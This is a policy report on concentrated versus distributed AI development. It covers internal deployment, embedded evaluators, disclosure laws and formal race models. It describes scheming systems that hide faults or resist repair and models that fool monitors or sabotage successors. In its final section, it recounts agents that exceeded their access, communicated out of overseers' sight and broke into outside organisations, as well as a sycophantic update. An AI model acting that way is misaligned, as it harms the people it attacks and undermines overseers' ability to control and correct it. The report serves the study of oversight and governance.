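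*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes a slower version. It argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. A state that gets most of its revenue from automated companies, for example, has less need to serve its voters. This can happen without an AI rebellion or a human coup.

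Drexler saw part of the problem when he wrote that harmful interactions among AI services would be routine and that a group of services might start to behave like an agent nobody had designed. He was fairly optimistic about catching this, because he thought small failures would usually come before large ones and researchers would learn from them. That is reasonable for failures people can recognize, but in Critch's story each step makes money for the company that takes it, so there may be no obvious accident to learn from.

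Hadshar and Davidson's argument about access gives people who favour distribution a stronger answer. A single project that automated most work would also make institutions less dependent on people, and its controllers would have little need to bargain with anyone. If several companies compete to sell advanced AI, more people have capable tools to follow what is happening and defend their interests. On this view, people would lose just as much influence if the technology were concentrated, and they would be less able to resist the loss.

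Good tools don't solve the problem of coordinating a slowdown, however. A single developer that notices a dangerous trend can slow its own work, but a thousand firms would each have to trust the others to slow down too, and the first to break the agreement would gain customers. A government could impose a common limit. A seller they all relied on could do the same, but it would then hold much of the power that advocates of selling widely want to disperse.

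## The case for few developers under many outside inspectors

A firm that rents an automated researcher can look for its faults, but the firm also gains a research workforce. Some people want outsiders to look for faults without gaining that workforce. They would leave advanced AI research to a few developers and let many more scientists, auditors and officials see what those developers are doing.

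### Why secrecy might cost a developer control

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025). He guessed that a leading company typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected companies to keep their secrets longer once AI systems could do the research, partly because fewer employees would need to know. He thought their leaders would also have strong motives for silence, such as fear of a public backlash, faster rivals, or a government that might shut them down.

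A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the newest systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and choose which warnings to act on. Kokotajlo imagines someone proposing to retrain a system so that people could follow its reasoning. The retraining would be slow and expensive, would weaken the system, and might not work. A group in a hurry could easily turn that down, especially if the system had behaved well so far.

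Kokotajlo expects that after many alignment failures, developers will still be able to examine and repair the system. Other failures would lead the system to hide the problem or resist repair. If the system is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions, a single failure of this second kind could be catastrophic. He expects hurried, largely automated research to produce at least a few of them. He thinks secrecy would most likely produce a misaligned system that the people in charge believe is aligned.

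He used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can either way. He had also thought of openness as publishing a model's weights and code. He now favours a compromise that would keep the weights from terrorists but let the public know what the newest systems can do and criticise the people making the big decisions. Scientists could do alignment research on those systems and look for flaws in the safety case.

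Under Kokotajlo's proposal, chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret. Once their systems passed certain benchmark scores, companies would publish the best results of their internal models. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model in internal use. Companies would also publish their safety cases, which employees could criticise online without prior approval. Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem, although the same small group would still make the decisions. He is less sure of these measures than of the argument behind them.

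More reviewers would help only if they brought different methods. Ten thousand researchers running the standard alignment tests would probably miss a system like the one Anthropic deliberately misaligned. But ten thousand people are more likely than a few dozen to invent a better test, especially if they can try it on the actual model.

### Rules for systems behind closed doors

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, worry most that a developer could unknowingly use a scheming system, one that covertly pursues misaligned goals, to automate its research or even replace its safety researchers. The system could gain access and computing power through its ordinary work. They also fear that a company whose internal systems improved very fast could gain enough power to disrupt a democracy before anyone outside noticed.

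They recommend overlapping safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses. Before any internal use of a model, a company would test it for scheming and write a system card describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. The company would share the card with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. It would also restrict who could use its strongest systems, and for what. A technical team would monitor internal use, and a board would supervise the decisions. Companies and governments would plan together for emergencies.

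Much of this is self-supervision, because the team and the board would be part of the company. Kokotajlo wants a public argument, while Stix and colleagues would inform a selected few. But they do offer companies a reason to cooperate, since a government might provide energy and better security in exchange for the information.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of specific questions for developers to answer.

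| Category | Example of a question | What an outsider could learn | What a developer might fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from released ones, for instance in hacking ability? | How far public knowledge lags behind | Rivals hear of a new model early |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? | How easily a bad change could reach the next model | Rivals learn how the company organises its research |
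| Safety mitigations | Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors? | Whether the safeguards hold against a system that resists them | Attackers, or the model itself, learn the weak points |
| Governance | Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how will it respond? | Whether a plan exists before an incident | The answer is embarrassing |

Suppose the company running the code-filter project answered the usage question by saying that experts read 95% of the changes to its training pipeline. An outsider could ask about the other 5%, and whether the filter's grades count as changes, since an expert who approves the filter's code may never look at the million grades it produces.

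Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish a summary and send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues admit that a developer could understate its risks and that outsiders would struggle to check. But they think the incentive to mislead is weak, because regulators could later use a written report against the company.

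That seems too optimistic if nobody can see the records behind the report. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* (2026). This doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but readers of the public report had no way to know that it understated the acceleration.

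### Evaluators with a desk in the office

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring embedded evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes these evaluators as working inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff.

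Until recently, outside testers often examined only the finished model, shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that is too late to catch a model that sabotages its successor during internal use. Tests of a finished model also reveal little about the company that built it, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo had a stake in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

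Anthropic has so far gone further. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic holds back the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Even METR staff on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work.

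Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test claims such as "Training did not incentivize subversion". METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will look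 for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

These terms fall short of an employee's access. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that the field has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and praises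 the choice of partners, but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

Both programmes are also far smaller than the one Kokotajlo proposed. Six evaluators would enlarge a group of three dozen insiders by a sixth, whereas he wanted to make it at least ten times as large. OpenAI's free access for 100,000 academic researchers doesn't make up the difference, because it covers ChatGPT models but not those still in internal use.

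### What the law asks for

Embedded evaluation is voluntary, and so is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the leading American developers promised in late September to work with independent auditors or evaluators. There are also laws on internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares them as they stood in January 2026.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must also send the state a confidential summary of these risks every quarter and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must give employees who work on such risks an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January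 2027, is nearly identical, but it requires most incident reports within 72 hours, makes developers register with the state and has no whistleblower provisions.

Both states require a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to others. A company that kept its best automated researcher to itself would therefore have to tell the public less about it than about a weaker model it released.

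The EU AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, which arguably includes internal deployment. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think the exemption shouldn't protect a company using AI to develop commercial models, but Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026) treats the Act's coverage of internal deployment as an open question. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life. They also agree to submit a detailed report on each model, including how they have used it to develop or evaluate other models, but only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety process.

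Kwon and Casper find three gaps across these laws, one of which is unclear scope. California and New York tell developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It is unclear, for example, whether using an agent to grade training data for a week would count.

The rules also assume that a system stays much the same between assessments. A company might assess a model in January and then give it new tools and extra training every day in February. If the company judged each change too small to matter, it would not have to provide an update before the next quarterly summary, even if together the changes made the model far more capable. At the pace Greenblatt expects from automated research, at least a year's worth of ordinary progress would happen in a quarter.

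The third gap is that regulators learn about an internal system mostly from its owner, whereas customers, journalists and competitors notice the faults of a product on sale. Neither state has an independent way to verify the summaries it receives. A proposed federal law would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

### One watched project, many sellers

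Inspectors would have an easier job if the riskiest work happened in one place. Under the compromise mentioned earlier, a single, closely monitored project would do the base training (the first stage) and check the result for catastrophic risks. Its only other permitted activity would be building AI research agents for its own work, so it couldn't sell products, charge monopoly prices or use its models for political lobbying. Several private companies would adapt its models into products, test each one for its intended use and compete to sell them. Because only the central project could increase the computing power used in base training, Western developers would no longer race one another at that stage.

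Automated researchers would still help build their own successors inside one organisation. This is the main danger of a concentrated arrangement, and the proposal relies on monitoring to contain it. The monitors would also have to follow the models after they left the project, because a company could do a lot of reinforcement learning on a well-behaved base model and turn it into a misaligned product. METR's first assignment at OpenAI concerns that type of training. It's unclear whether the rules could confine such a powerful project to its narrow job, and a foreign government could still race against it.

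### Would disclosure help rivals?

Any scheme for outside scrutiny creates some risk that competitors will learn from it. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research. Charnock and colleagues add that a company might speed up just from learning that a rival had moved much of its computing power to internal research. The next section covers formal models of how information affects racing, which bear on the size of this effect.

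Kokotajlo replies that secrecy mostly hides information from the wrong people. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from Soviet spies, and he expects China's government to know what American AI companies are doing whether or not the American public does. His argument is less convincing for American competitors, who presumably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project. Letting 10,000 researchers use unreleased models could also give rivals material for distillation, even if the developer monitored that use closely.

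Developers can limit how much their disclosures help rivals by choosing what to disclose and to whom. A safety case explains why a system is unlikely to cause harm, which does little to help a rival build a similar system. Charnock and colleagues suggest delaying some disclosures and giving sensitive figures only to regulators or to evaluators under confidentiality agreements. METR's report similarly gave an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving but left out the details of what was driving the speed-up.

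This works less well when the same fact matters to both safety and competition. A new training method might explain both a jump in capability and why a model has started to hide its reasoning. Reuters reports that disputes over such information have been a main sticking point between companies and evaluators.

### Inspectors who need an invitation

Critics also doubt that evaluators can be tough on a company that decides whether to let them in. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and both had sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish. Anthropic is paying Accenture, with which it already has a joint business group. In an open letter mentioned in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Stanciuc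 (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

Employees may also have reason to keep quiet. OpenAI fired three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, a co-author of *AI Behind Closed Doors*, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators will learn less if employees think they could be fired for talking to them.

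METR's record suggests that an evaluator can be useful even when it depends on a company's goodwill. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It criticised Anthropic's public risk report while relying on Anthropic for the evidence. It also persuaded four companies to give it access to their best internal models for the pilot in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and, as Charnock and colleagues note, found several new weaknesses.

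But this evidence comes from companies that agreed to an inspection. A developer with more to hide could refuse, end the arrangement after a bad report, or let the evaluators in and ignore their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the effort "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

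For now, California can require a company to send a summary but can't check it, while METR can check Anthropic's records only as long as Anthropic allows it. A law could require large developers to admit accredited evaluators, who would be paid from a common fund. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes the parallel is imperfect. Kwon and Casper cite the government inspectors who work on-site at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors answer to a regulator that can shut a reactor down. If METR's team at Anthropic found an automated researcher corrupting its successor, it could warn the company and the public, but Anthropic would still decide whether to stop the training run.

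## Whether more competing firms take less care

A developer that finds a fault in a training run has to consider what its rivals will do while it stops. In most formal models of this problem, extra competitors make everyone less careful, but there are exceptions. The exceptions matter because selling automated researchers can affect competition in several ways. It can create new AI developers, help existing ones catch up, or just supply firms that never build a model.

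### A race that cutting corners can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

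A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with caution. When μ is large, a less skilled team can't close much of the gap by taking less care.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. With enmity e, taking the win from a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it also loses ε/n from the added risk of disaster in races it would have won anyway. Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain and loss are equal, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then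 1 − μ/(en), which rises with more teams or more enmity. If μ is at least en, teams don't lower their safety at all, and the chance of disaster is zero.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. The chance of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

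If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. For larger μ, the chance is higher than this formula gives by (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

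| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Doubling the enmity to 1 raises the first two figures in the top row to 50% and 80%.

Going from two teams to five usually raises the risk. When teams know only their own capability and μ = 5, however, the risk falls by more than half, because only weak teams cut corners and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. In the top row at μ = 5, extra teams make no difference, because no team gains enough from cutting corners to do it.

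Selling automated researchers could make those exceptions less likely. If several AI developers rented the same system, their capabilities would probably become more alike, which has much the same effect as lowering μ. Each developer would then have more to gain from skipping a precaution. They would still differ in computing power and staff, so the effect might be small.

### Luck, secrecy and the chance to respond

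In real research the best team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states in which luck partly determines the winner. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead makes a state very likely to win. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state can greatly improve its chance of winning by giving up a little safety.

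*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a similar contest between two players and gives a formula for the size of the effect. A player who races instead of pausing multiplies its odds of winning by e^((1 − s)/σ), where e is about 2.718, s is the racer's safety level (0.85 in the paper), and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. If two players are equally capable and only one races, the racer wins 82% of the time when σ = 0.1 but only 54% of the time when σ = 1. At σ = 1, the small advantage from racing is hardly worth a 15% risk of disaster.

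Luck also changes how information affects safety. Armstrong and his co-authors had found that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that it is never more dangerous for competitors to know nobody's strength, including their own, but real competitors usually know at least their own. If they then learn each other's strength, they take more care when they are far apart and cut safety to get ahead when they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, sharing this information is more dangerous than keeping it private only in very decisive races.

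The Cold War provides examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that buildup. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space and helped start a race. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they aren't much of a test.

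For AI companies, this suggests that disclosing the size of a developer's lead could either weaken or strengthen its rivals' efforts to catch up. A rival might give up on overtaking the leader if a report showed it was a year ahead, but try harder if the lead was only two weeks. Neither model covers a disclosure from which rivals could learn how to go faster, which was the danger Anthropic cited when it redacted METR's report.

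Researchers also disagree about what a team does when it falls behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which tested people, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Players also responded to what their opponent had just done. A stylised game is weak evidence about companies, which have lawyers and boards, but the result suggests that a trailing firm may be a bigger worry than the leader.

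Companies can watch one another and change course, but models in which each firm chooses its safety level only once leave this out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and whenever the more capable firm's capabilities exceed it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. In the model, both firms race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high, even without a government telling them to. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

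Mutual restraint works only if each firm would notice the other speeding up. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy therefore makes racing worse in this case, although it often helps in the one-shot model. This result seems more relevant to automated research inside a company, where progress could be fast and rivals would be watching for it. It also supports disclosing internal capabilities even if the developer never sells them.

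### Two labs, three labs, five labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the effect of adding labs. In Gan's model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, and the labs also compete for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives early.

With N labs, each lab counts only one Nth of the danger its own speed adds. It will accept another month of delay only if the delay cuts the total hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to lose. For three labs, Gan uses r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which gives a threshold of about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three, one of them would still win the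 prize, and they would accept a month of delay that cut the hazard by at least 0.25%.

The resulting chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. A common limit on research would lower the three-lab figure to 6%. Gan took the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research, so these figures aren't forecasts. Comparing the figures is more informative than any one of them, though the comparison also depends on those choices.

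Gan's main calculation assumes that, at a given pace, the total hazard stays the same however many labs share it. In a second version, each new lab adds its own hazard. Individual labs may then slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

Requiring more safety work doesn't fully solve the problem either. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk with three labs would fall from 75% to about 54%. The labs would offset part of the benefit by taking computing power away from customers and racing harder.

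### When nobody is racing

Several well-meaning firms can be more dangerous than one even if none of them wants to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. If the step is harmful and each member wrongly approves it with probability p, the chance that at least one of n members goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

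If each actor independently has a 5% chance of taking a harmful step by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 5% with one actor, 23% with five and 64% with twenty. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or generally overoptimistic, because the most optimistic actor decides for the whole group.

For automated research, the step might be publishing the weights of a dangerous model, or letting a system train its successor without human review. Here n should count only the firms that can take that step. If a thousand firms rent a research service, only the provider can publish its weights, so n is still 1. But if fifty of those firms use the service to build their own models, all fifty can skip human review.

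The formula also assumes that firms make mistakes independently. Twenty firms that trust the same faulty safety test will tend to make the same mistake. The chance that any of them goes ahead is then closer to 5% than to 64%, but if one does, most of the others probably will too.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that when any member of a group can act alone, each should become more cautious as the group grows. In one of their examples, a lone actor should proceed whenever it estimates the benefit to be above zero. With four actors, each should wait until its estimate exceeds 1, the size of a typical error in these estimates. That advice suits scientists who share a goal better than companies that would lose a market by waiting.

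The same arithmetic can make a slowdown less likely. If five firms must all agree to a pause and each wrongly refuses with probability 5%, the pause fails 23% of the time. A single project can pause without anyone else's consent, although its own managers may still be wrong.

### One reckless lab or one responsible one

In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson accept that several Western projects would race more than a single project would, but they doubt that the difference is large. This is partly because governments can regulate private developers. For example, governments could require a central body to approve any training run that would produce a much more capable model. Teams inside a single project might also race one another, and companies may compete on safety, as described earlier.

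Merging the Western projects could also make a race with China worse. China might speed up in response, and it would be politically hard to stop a project at the critical moment if its purpose was to beat China. Hadshar and Davidson note that pooling computing power might help by increasing the American lead, which would leave more room to pause, but they don't know which effect would be larger.

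One reader replied that racing wasn't the only problem, because any project that builds very capable AI could produce a misaligned system. If each project had a 5% chance of disaster, the reader argued, there should be as few as possible, even when nobody is in a hurry. The reader also thought that an aligned system built three months before a misaligned one wouldn't offer much protection, because killing or extorting people is easier than defending them.

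Davidson answered that one responsible lab could improve matters for everyone. It might find an alignment method that works on more powerful systems and share it, or run an experiment showing that ordinary training produces AIs that seek power. It might also show that careful development can make money, which would remove an excuse other labs have for being less careful. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

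The reader gave a shared alignment method a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk, but gave the experiment only 30% and the safer business practices 20%. The reader also doubted that companies would give their competitors valuable methods, and had seen little sign of a race to the top. Davidson thought one good lab would outweigh one bad one at the capability levels of the time and for the next few years, but conceded that this might not hold once AI could design weapons able to end the world.

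Davidson's concession seems right, and it makes his argument weakest for the most advanced automated researchers. A good alignment method helps only after other labs adopt it, whereas a system that escapes control can do harm without being adopted. The urn comparison also has a weakness, because labs that use similar training methods aren't making independent draws. If their shared method is sound, a fifth lab adds little danger, and if it is faulty, limiting the research to one lab may not protect anyone.

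### Are buyers in the race?

All these models concern organisations that build powerful AI. A drug company that rents an automated researcher to analyse its trials is trying to get more accurate trials than other drug companies, not to build a more capable model than the seller's. It may lose money if the system makes mistakes.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that rents a language model to several firms competing for the same customers. The model lowers the firms' costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The provider invests in safety first, then agrees a fee with each firm, and the firms can add safety training of their own. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so competition generally makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise their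 combined profits. The provider may spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit.

This result is nearly the opposite of the race models' result, but it covers a narrower range of risks. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that the buyer pays for every accident. The model therefore leaves out the case described earlier, in which a system serves the drug company well but biases its own successor. The result is also mathematical, so it doesn't show how much care actual buyers take.

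A firm that rents the same service to build competing models is in the race. In the version of Armstrong's model where everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 80%. If the leader sells a service that halves its lead, its safety level drops to 40%, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 60%. A real seller would try to avoid such a sale, which is one reason to forbid customers from building rival models.

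Gan finds one case in which sharing would stop the race instead. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead by working faster, and every lab would bear the full danger its research added. In Gan's model, labs would then slow to the pace a common rule would set. Renting out an automated researcher shares much less than that, since the seller keeps the weights and usually the newest version. Gan also notes that private research and delays in publishing would restart the race. The model leaves out foreign rivals who could use the published findings.

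Careful buyers don't necessarily make AI developers careful. A thousand drug companies and banks may all want reliable tools, but their spending makes it more valuable to be the leading seller. Five developers could race for those customers even if no customer ever trained a model.

### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The change is close to what the models predict, since it makes caution depend on lead time. It is also fairly direct evidence that a company that cares about safety lets its rivals' progress affect its rules. It doesn't show what Anthropic would have done with fewer rivals or none.

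In September Amodei called on the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from new competitors.

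A chief executive who wants to slow down but fears being overtaken has good reason to ask for a joint slowdown. In Gan's calculations, one lab that moves to the safer pace alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals slow down only partway. A voluntary promise by all the labs wouldn't last either, since each would gain by speeding up again. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead might make the same appeal, so we can't tell from the statements alone which motive was stronger.

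Gan points out that the White House Accord, signed later that month, has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much as before from going faster. The executives had endorsed slowing down in general but had not accepted a common pace.

Despite competition, companies also paused some training and held back a release that year, as a later section describes. These companies already both sell their AI and use it privately, so their behaviour is better evidence about rivalry between a few large developers than about what would happen if one of them stopped selling.

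## Who has noticed AI failures first, insiders or outsiders

A developer can slow down to fix a fault only after someone has found it. In the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, employees often saw the first sign of trouble, but sometimes only an outsider showed how serious it was.

| What went wrong | Who noticed | How long it took | Private or on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update made ChatGPT flatter its users (April 2025) | Users, though some OpenAI testers had doubts before the release | About two days | On sale |
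| Claude models broke into three organisations during tests (from April 2026) | Anthropic reported it | Disclosed on 30 July | Private tests, with at least one internal model |
| OpenAI agents in training set up an unauthorised message board and reached the internet (May 2026) | An OpenAI team | About two weeks | Private |
| OpenAI agents posted on a German wiki and other websites (about May to July 2026) | Outside researchers; unnamed OpenAI staff say they already knew | Public in early September | Private |
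| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal (18 June 2026) | OpenAI, in a later review | Up to 55 days | Private |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face (11–13 July 2026) | Hugging Face | Five days at most; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Mostly a private model, with a small part played by one on sale |

### Flattery that users could see

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas and agreeing with whatever they told it. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that by 27 April it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended.

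Some of OpenAI's testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the results of its standard tests looked good, and a trial with a small group of users suggested that people liked the new version. OpenAI's release checks didn't test for flattery, so the company had only the testers' impressions to weigh against those results, and it released the model.

Users could show that the model was too flattering but could not explain why. OpenAI's staff traced the flattery to several changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreement highly, so customer feedback had helped cause the flattery that customer complaints later exposed. This is evidence against the view that buyers will reliably push a seller towards safety.

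### Two halves of one break-in

The first warnings of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, appeared inside OpenAI. On 12 May, agents in training began leaving one another notes on a shared internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using this message board around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.

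A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on duty traced the activity to a test of the agents' hacking skills, noticed the message board, and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had taken control of the server. The responders took it offline, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that agents in supposedly separate tests had been communicating, or why that mattered.

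Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which caught the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. The company announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model or whose. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

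OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a day after another alert about its own systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role the following day.

So employees were the first to notice the misbehaviour, but the victim detected the attack before they did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. Several people had seen part of the problem by early July, so it's hard to blame the late response on a shortage of observers. They needed someone who understood what the messages meant and had the authority to stop the tests.

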